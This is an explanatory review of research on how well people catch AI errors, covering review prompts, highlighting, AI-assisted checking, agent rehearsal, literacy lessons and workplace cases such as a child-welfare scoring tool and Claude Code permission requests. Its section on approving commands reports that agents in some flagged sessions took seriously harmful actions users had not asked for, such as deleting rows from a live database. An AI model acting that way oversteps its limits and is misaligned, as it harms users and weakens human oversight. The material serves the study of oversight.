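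One plausible reason why asking about assumptions would work better than asking "what if" is that it can direct people to an error already in the AI's work instead of a hypothetical one. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The assumptions prompt led her back to a step of the plan, where she noticed that the AI seemed to be assuming it had information that wasn't in the source document. At the clinic, "What did the assistant assume about the doctor's day?" could lead the coordinator to the missing break, whereas "What would happen if the booking step failed?" would get him thinking about a step that had worked.

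Ghosh and colleagues compared the groups' mental workload rather than their time, and found no significant difference. They also write that people found the what-if prompt more helpful, but the ratings of the two single prompts didn't differ significantly. People rated only the combination higher, even though it did no better than the assumptions prompt alone.

The session took about an hour, and participants could earn a bonus for writing good feedback. A coordinator who saw the same question 50 times a day might soon pick an answer without reading the plan.

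### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

A stricter kind of cognitive forcing makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this with 48 physicians who judged whether recorded heart sounds were normal. One group listened, gave a verdict and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's recommendation and could listen again before making a final decision. The other group saw the recommendation from the start.

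In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not help the physicians as the AI became less reliable. Few of them mentioned the decline without being asked.

People who have already formed their own answer can still miss that an AI is getting worse, because a disagreement is weak evidence of an AI error when the person is often wrong too. Suppose a physician is right about 70% of recordings and the AI about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34% of recordings, and the AI is right in about four out of five of those cases, so the physician should usually defer to the AI.

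Now the AI's accuracy falls to 60%. When they disagree, it is right only about two times in five, so she should usually stand by her own verdict. But disagreements have only risen to 46% of recordings, or about nine in 20 instead of seven, and she could easily put the difference down to chance or a bad day. If she still believes the AI is 90% accurate, she will keep accepting its verdict over her own.

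Judging first should work better where people can be nearly certain of their own answer. A coordinator who has read a doctor's request for a break knows that a schedule without one is wrong. But to form an independent view of a whole schedule, he would have to make one himself, which would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. He could do something quicker, such as listing what the schedule must include before he opens it, though none of these experiments tried that.

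### Marking the doubtful passages

Highlighting is meant to save reviewers from guessing where errors might be. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024), by Renée Gosline of MIT and colleagues, several of them from the consulting firm Accenture, describes an experiment with 140 of the firm's research professionals. Participants wrote company summaries using AI-generated text that had no highlighting, a moderate amount, or a lot. The highlights pointed to possible errors and omissions.

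People with highlights caught more of the errors and omissions. Heavy highlighting made them noticeably slower but moderate highlighting did not, so the researchers favour a modest amount of friction. This is an early result from one company's staff, and it is better evidence of how much well-placed highlights help than of how well ordinary software would place them.

Highlighting that misses some errors could lead people to catch fewer overall. Suppose the coordinator catches 60% of errors without highlighting. The clinic then installs software that highlights half of the errors, and he catches 90% of the highlighted ones, or 45 out of every 100 errors. To match his earlier rate, he would also have to catch at least 15 of the 50 that the software missed, or 30%. If he reads only the highlighted lines, his catch rate drops to 45%, though he will probably think it has improved.

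Students in the 1999 flight simulator experiment missed events that their automated aid hadn't announced. The green ticks in the redesigned agent trace may have had a similar effect on confidence. An experiment on highlighting therefore needs to count highlighted and unhighlighted errors separately. It also needs to include some false highlights on correct text, which could raise the false alarm rate.

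Omissions are harder to flag because software can't highlight a break that isn't in the schedule. It has to compare the schedule with the request, which is the check the coordinator was supposed to make.

### Getting an AI to help with the check

A more ambitious idea is to have an AI do part of the reviewer's thinking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some were factual questions, some asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, so most were unlike office work. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

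People answered questions alone or with one of two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest for the person to answer.

| | Alone | With candidate answers (Sonnet) | Alone | With smaller questions (Gemini) |
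|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

("Alone" appears twice because Sonnet and Gemini got different questions wrong. The published figures imply the second row and the last.)

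Overall accuracy barely changed because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. People working alone answered 127 of those correctly, but people who saw Sonnet's candidates answered only about 71 correctly. On the questions Sonnet got right, people who saw its candidates answered about 48 more correctly than people working alone. This is a worse result for oversight, because the purpose of having a person check an AI is to catch its errors.

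One can calculate d′ by counting a person's right answer as a catch when the AI was wrong, and a person's wrong answer as a false alarm when the AI was right. By this rough measure, the candidate answers made people worse at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers. The smaller questions left that ability about the same and made people go along with the AI more often.

People also became more willing to approve plans in the robot tasks, which are closer to ordinary reviewing. Their accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

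The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% compares people who answered independently with people who answered with an AI's suggestions in front of them. It is not quite a fall in the catch rate, because the people working alone had no AI answer to review. Shi and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that people were assigned to them at random, so some of the difference may come from differences between the groups. The Sonnet and Gemini answers that defined "right" and "wrong" sometimes came from versions that could search the web, while the versions helping people could not. That probably matters most for the factual questions, where accuracy fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers.

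Still, the fall is large, and it appeared with both kinds of help. The researchers offered alternatives, and hid which one was the AI's top answer, to stop people from simply accepting that answer. Yet on the deception questions, when the top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, because these were yes-or-no questions. Perhaps the AI gave a more persuasive reason for its top answer.

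The smaller questions could mislead people in a less obvious way. In one case, people had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Gemini answered a series of smaller questions, including which reply was better overall, and every answer favoured the same reply. The long list of answers looked like careful thought but only repeated one opinion. All three people who saw it chose that reply, which was wrong, and they took between 57 and 347 seconds. Three people working alone all chose correctly, in 27 to 80 seconds.

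In another case, participants had to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's own final answer was correct, but participants saw only the smaller questions. Each started from a different filled-in birth date, and they ended up with three different wrong directors. Across the study, people often took much longer with help, and the extra time did not reliably make them more accurate.

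### Two answers or part of the work?

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had earlier compared similar methods in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They gave people help only on the questions where the AI was least confident, where a person's contribution should be most valuable.

Showing people the AI's top two answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the 122 test questions. The AI alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. So people did better mainly by adopting correct answers, with little sign that they had become better at spotting wrong ones.

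Having the AI delegate part of the work to people had mixed results. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, sent people those it was unsure of, and then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions, but fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on only about a dozen questions. On the long texts, people received only 0.5% of the smaller questions, so their answers can hardly explain the gain.

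Delegation didn't help with detecting deception, for a reason that also applies to ordinary reviewing. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving oddly. An AI that split up the clinic's schedule might likewise have the coordinator confirm each appointment time but not check whether anything was missing.

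Showing the top two answers did no clear harm where the AI was wrong, but people in Shi and colleagues' study did much worse in such cases when they saw candidate answers. The choice of questions may explain the difference. When an AI is unsure, its second answer has a fair chance of being right, and the reasons it gives may sound less certain. Shi and colleagues included questions on which the AI was confident and wrong. Reviewers most need to catch these errors because nothing in the AI's behaviour reveals them.

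### Keeping the two judgements apart

If seeing the AI's answer makes people's own judgement worse, one remedy is to collect the two judgements separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compare the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides, with one that gets an independent judgement from each.

In Shi and colleagues' data, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions each time, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The AI's confidence and the people's confidence didn't show reliably enough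 which of them had made the mistake.

Instead of choosing automatically, a clinic could send the disagreements to a second person, who would look at the doctor's request. That is only worthwhile if there aren't too many disagreements and if getting the first person's independent judgement takes little effort.

A simpler option is to show people the evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict. The coordinator would see the doctor's request beside the schedule, with no green tick. He'd still have to compare them, but he wouldn't have to find the request first, and he'd have no verdict to agree with.

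### Rehearsing with an agent before it acts

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that invites speakers to a seminar series and schedules their talks. Before the agent emails anyone, the user rehearses with simulated invitees, such as a professor who answers only after three reminders. The user approves or edits each plan and email, and sets policies such as when to send a reminder. If a reply raises something the policies don't cover, like a request to speak by video, the agent stops to ask the user and keeps the answer for later cases.

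Rehearsal could help people catch errors by showing them what the agent doesn't know while mistakes are still harmless. One organiser had an invitee who had heard that the seminars were on Fridays, but they had since moved to Thursdays. She added this to the agent's notes during the rehearsals so that the real invitation wouldn't confuse him. However, her first set of rehearsals, for ten slots and more than 20 possible speakers, was spread over four days and five meetings.

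The evaluation measured how well the software worked and how people felt about it. On 100 test messages, the agent was right 93% of the time about whether its policies covered the message. That figure doesn't separate missed problems from needless interruptions, and overall accuracy has the same weakness as a measure of human reviewers.

Ten people then used the system in two sessions. Their ratings of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7, and their comfort with letting an AI write and send the first invitations rose from about 2.7 to 4.6. Two organisers used it for three real events and found it useful. None of these results measured whether people catch more of the agent's errors.

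Some of these results could be a warning. Participants' trust in letting similar systems act for them rose from 3.2 to 5.0, while their ratings of AI's reliability stayed about the same. One participant said that because the agent flagged problems, they now skimmed everything else. That is sensible if the flags cover the errors that matter. But the agent looks for gaps in its policies only when invitees write something unexpected, so it wouldn't flag a wrong date in one of its own emails. To find out whether rehearsal makes people better overseers, Long and colleagues could plant such a date after the second session and see who sends the email.

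### Teaching people about AI's mistakes

Instead of changing the interface, an employer could give reviewers a short lesson. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested one in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). High school students first read either a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, or an unrelated text. They then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

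Overall, the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The lesson didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more of the correct suggestions. It seems to have made them more suspicious of suggestions in general, without making them better at telling which ones were wrong.

That makes sense, because a text about how language models fail doesn't help a student see that a particular answer to a particular puzzle is wrong. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* got more specific feedback. They learned which of their own solutions had worked and then targeted their checks better, though practice may explain part of the improvement. The contrast suggests teaching the coordinator with schedules he has approved by mistake rather than with a general talk on AI.

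### Better discrimination or just more suspicion?

Of all these changes, the assumptions prompt has the strongest evidence that it helps people tell errors from correct work, because the people who used it missed the fewest errors and raised the fewest false alarms. The evidence is still weak, since the prompt showed no clear advantage over no prompt. Highlighting can also help, but the person or system that places the highlights then does part of the work of identifying errors, and a reviewer with poor highlights might do worse than one with none. Giving people feedback on the errors they missed is worth testing in a trial with a control group.

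The literacy lesson made people more suspicious of the AI. But candidate answers and ready-made smaller questions made people less inclined to go against it, whether it was right or wrong, and often slowed them down. Having physicians judge each recording first added a step but didn't protect them when the AI failed.

The more promising changes direct people to something specific they can check, such as an assumption, a doubtful sentence or a kind of bug they missed last time. A general warning doesn't identify anything to check, and people have less reason to keep looking once an AI has given them an answer. If this pattern holds, the clinic should pay to show the doctor's request next to the schedule before it buys a second AI to review the first.

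## Do people catch AI errors in real workplaces?

A real clinic coordinator, unlike a participant playing one in an online experiment, knows the doctor and will hear from her if her break is missing from the schedule. But he also reviews schedules every day with the phone ringing, and most of them are correct. Experiments could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well reviewers catch errors at work.

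In most workplaces, nobody knows which of the AI's outputs were wrong, so it is hard to tell whether people catch the errors. Researchers have instead planted errors in realistic simulations with professionals, and in one case studied a fault in software that an agency was already using.

### Nurses who knew the ward

On a labour ward, a "resource nurse" assigns each patient a nurse and a room. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 24 physicians and registered nurses did this job in a detailed simulation. Each played four ten-minute rounds, and about every minute a small robot or the computer suggested a move, which they accepted or rejected. The advice was good in two rounds and bad in two, and nobody told the participants which.

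The system was simpler than today's assistants. It had learned from about 3,000 decisions by seven experienced resource nurses, and it ranked possible moves by how likely those nurses were to choose them. The top-ranked move served as good advice and the lowest-ranked move as bad advice.

| Source of advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) |
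| Computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

Together, these figures give a catch rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 11%, which correspond to a d′ of about 2.4 and almost no response bias. Most of the online participants in earlier sections did much worse.

The false alarm rate may be slightly overstated. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018), 15 labour nurses accepted 114 of 129 good suggestions and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones. (These nurses were probably also in the larger study, so the result isn't independent.) Some of the "good" advice they rejected would have put heart patients in an ordinary room. The nurses knew that one room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment, but the algorithm did not account for this.

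But many of the bad suggestions were easy to spot. Some were impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room, and others were possible but poor, such as sending a patient to triage just after surgery. The researchers don't report the two kinds separately. If half were impossible and participants rejected all of those, they still rejected nearly 80% of the poor ones. But the poor ones were the worst moves the algorithm could find, and participants could check a suggestion by looking at the ward on the same screen.

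Half of the advice was also wrong, which is far more than an employer would tolerate, and the order of the rounds suggests that this affected the results. People who started with two rounds of good advice accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad suggestions in the third round. Those who received bad advice from the start accepted 6.7% in their second round. This is weak evidence, because the comparison is between different people and rests on 13 accepted suggestions. By the fourth round, the people who had started with good advice accepted only about 5% of bad suggestions, so any false sense of security was brief, though it might last longer if bad advice came once a month instead of once a minute.

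### Call workers and a faulty score

The best evidence from real workplaces comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 by the risk that the child would later enter care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of entering care was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

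The county later found that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, partly because the software wrongly read some of a family's records as zero. No ethics board would let researchers plant such errors, but because these were accidental, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

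Workers sent 66% of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, but only 57% of those the tool had marked mandatory by mistake. They corrected more strongly for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. These extra investigations were often warranted. Of the families investigated in this range, more than half of those with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

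Still, subtracting 57% from 100% doesn't give the share of errors that workers caught. The score measured long-term risk, so a worker could have a good reason, such as an alarming call, to investigate a family with a low score. The figures also don't show that anyone realised a score was wrong. A worker who ignored the tool and relied on the call and the records would also have agreed more often with the correct score than with the faulty one.

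Workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely after the tool arrived, so they did pay some attention to it. The investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% for cases whose correct score would have made an investigation "mandatory". Workers seem to have combined the score with what they already knew, which protected many families from the fault even though the workers apparently didn't discover it.

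De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the information and experience the workers had besides the score. The workers had heard the call, they could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool misread them, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An online participant with a one-page brief has none of these advantages. If the clinic coordinator had taken the doctor's request himself, he might have noticed the missing break without checking anything.

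### A scientist working with agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes an X-ray laboratory that used much newer AI. In three experiments reported in November 2026, one scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew charts. The three experiments lasted more than 50 active hours.

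The scientist caught 3 of the specialists' 24 recorded errors in the first session (12%), 8 of 64 in the second (12%) and 15 of 57 in the third (26%). The lead agent caught between 40% and 50%, and the specialists caught most of the remaining errors themselves.

The scientist often caught errors by looking at a chart and knowing what the sample should look like. In one case, the measurements had drifted toward the wrong one of two crystal structures. In another, an agent had reported the orientation of rods where the data contained no valid peak to measure it from. The scientist also noticed on a map of the measurement points that they lay 0.05 mm apart, although the agents were supposed to be able to place them as close as 0.01 mm. The lead agent had checked the setting for this minimum spacing and found it correct, but the program wasn't applying it.

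These percentages count only errors that somebody caught, so they overstate the scientist's catch rate. If the team overlooked as many specialist errors in the third session as it found, the scientist caught 13% of the total, not 26%. AI models identified and labelled the errors, although a human annotator agreed with 18 of the 21 correction histories they checked. All three sessions involved the same scientist, so the rise to 26% could reflect practice, more data analysis in the later session, or chance.

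The agents could find a coding mistake faster than a person could, so a low share isn't necessarily a failure. The scientist was most useful for errors that were visible on the map but not in the code.

### Overrides are not corrections

Many organisations record how often staff overrule their software, but an override is evidence of oversight only if the software was wrong.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their other decisions could be corrections, mistakes or differences in values. The review also cites evidence that a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race predict when judges depart from an algorithm's advice in sentencing, which suggests that these departures may not be corrections of errors. In a study of 62 judges, however, some outperformed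 the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at using information it didn't have.

People can also have good reasons to override an AI that have nothing to do with errors. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) compares a theory of when caseworkers override an algorithm's recommendation with administrative records of the services they assigned. When places in a service opened up, caseworkers' overrides shifted toward that service. Similarly, a clinic manager might move an appointment because a room has become free. Counting this as a caught error would overstate how well she catches errors.

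Planning software offers a better test because its forecasts can later be checked against what happened. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues compared about 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies with actual sales. Planners' large changes to the software's forecasts tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones. Perhaps planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as that a customer had cancelled, and small ones out of habit or optimism.

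Records of people working with coding agents have the same limitation. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions from 707 software projects, counts corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work as user "pushback". Corrections include supplying information that the agent lacked, so adding a requirement the user forgot to mention counts as pushback even though the user hasn't caught an error.

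### Approving commands all day

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Users evidently can reject the agent's proposals, but they may reject plans more often because they have more opinions about them. Approving 97% of commands would also be fine if at least 97% of them were safe.

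In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with the worry that people stop reading the requests. The article doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous request was random, so testers with long sessions may also have differed in other ways.

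Anthropic compared the testers with an automatic check that it now uses in place of most permission requests. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that the testers had refused. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The company had a stake in this result, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automatic check stopped in the study. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Programmers might read more carefully when the files are their own.

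They don't seem to read much more carefully. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Some of these users may be checking the finished work instead, which could be a better use of their time, but approval records can't show whether they do.

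Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. When the automatic check was on, the figure was 2.4%. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may not be due to the check. The figures also exclude harmful actions that users stopped, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

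### Does expertise help in the field?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, experts in the subject still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

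This seems to support the finding in *Looks Fine to Me* that knowing the subject helps more than knowing the agent. But an AI model judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user corrected the agent, so users who successfully corrected an error were more likely to count as experts. The trouble was also visible in the session, so the analysis measures recovery from known problems and provides little evidence about finding hidden ones.

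### What workers say about their own checking

Surveys cover many more jobs than these studies do, but they record only what people remember and are willing to admit. Nicole Gillespie of the University of Melbourne and her colleagues, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

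The true share who have skipped a check is probably at least two-thirds, because people have more reason to hide careless work than to invent it. But skipping a check may be reasonable when little is at stake. The share who have made mistakes is harder to interpret, because people can report only the mistakes they know about.

### Why did some professionals do so much better than others?

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table compares the results above with those of the 2025 simulation in which primary care physicians answered patients' messages.

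| Setting | How often the AI was wrong | Stakes | Pace | Facts available for a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and physicians, simulated ward | Half of the suggestions | No real patients | About one suggestion a minute | The ward, on the same screen | Rejected 89% of bad advice |
| Physicians, simulated messages | 4 of 18 drafts | No real patients | 18 messages | The patient's message and their own knowledge | Missed two-thirds of faulty drafts |
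| Hotline call workers | Unknown, but most scores were right or close | Real children | Real calls, with time to look up records | The call and the county's records | Investigated 57% of wrongly marked cases, 66% of all marked cases |
| Scientist with X-ray agents | Unknown | Scarce instrument time | Live experiment | Charts, files and knowledge of the sample | Caught 12% to 26% of the specialists' known errors |
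| Paid coding testers | One planted command per session | None of their own files | Often dozens of requests | The text of the command | Caught 14% |

Expertise alone can't explain the pattern, because the physicians who answered messages were at least as qualified as the people on the simulated ward. The coding testers may have done poorly partly because errors were rare, but more than a fifth of the physicians' drafts were wrong, and the physicians still missed most of those.

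The effect of stakes is difficult to judge from these studies because the hotline, the only setting where a mistake could endanger someone, has no catch rate to compare with the others. None of the studies varied time pressure, either. The people on the ward had to answer while managing other patients and did well, so being busy doesn't always stop people from checking well, at least when the check takes a second or two.

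Access to the facts seems to matter more, but it isn't enough either. The physicians had the parent's message in front of them, and most still approved a plausible reply about a stomach bug. On the ward, a bad suggestion clashed with something people could see, such as an occupied bed. An AI-made schedule without a break is more like the stomach bug reply, because it doesn't clash with anything as visible.

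The people on the ward and the call workers also had practice at making the same decisions without AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who started after the tool arrived would have done as well, but they can't tell from their data. A clinic will face the same question when it hires a coordinator who has never made a schedule by hand.
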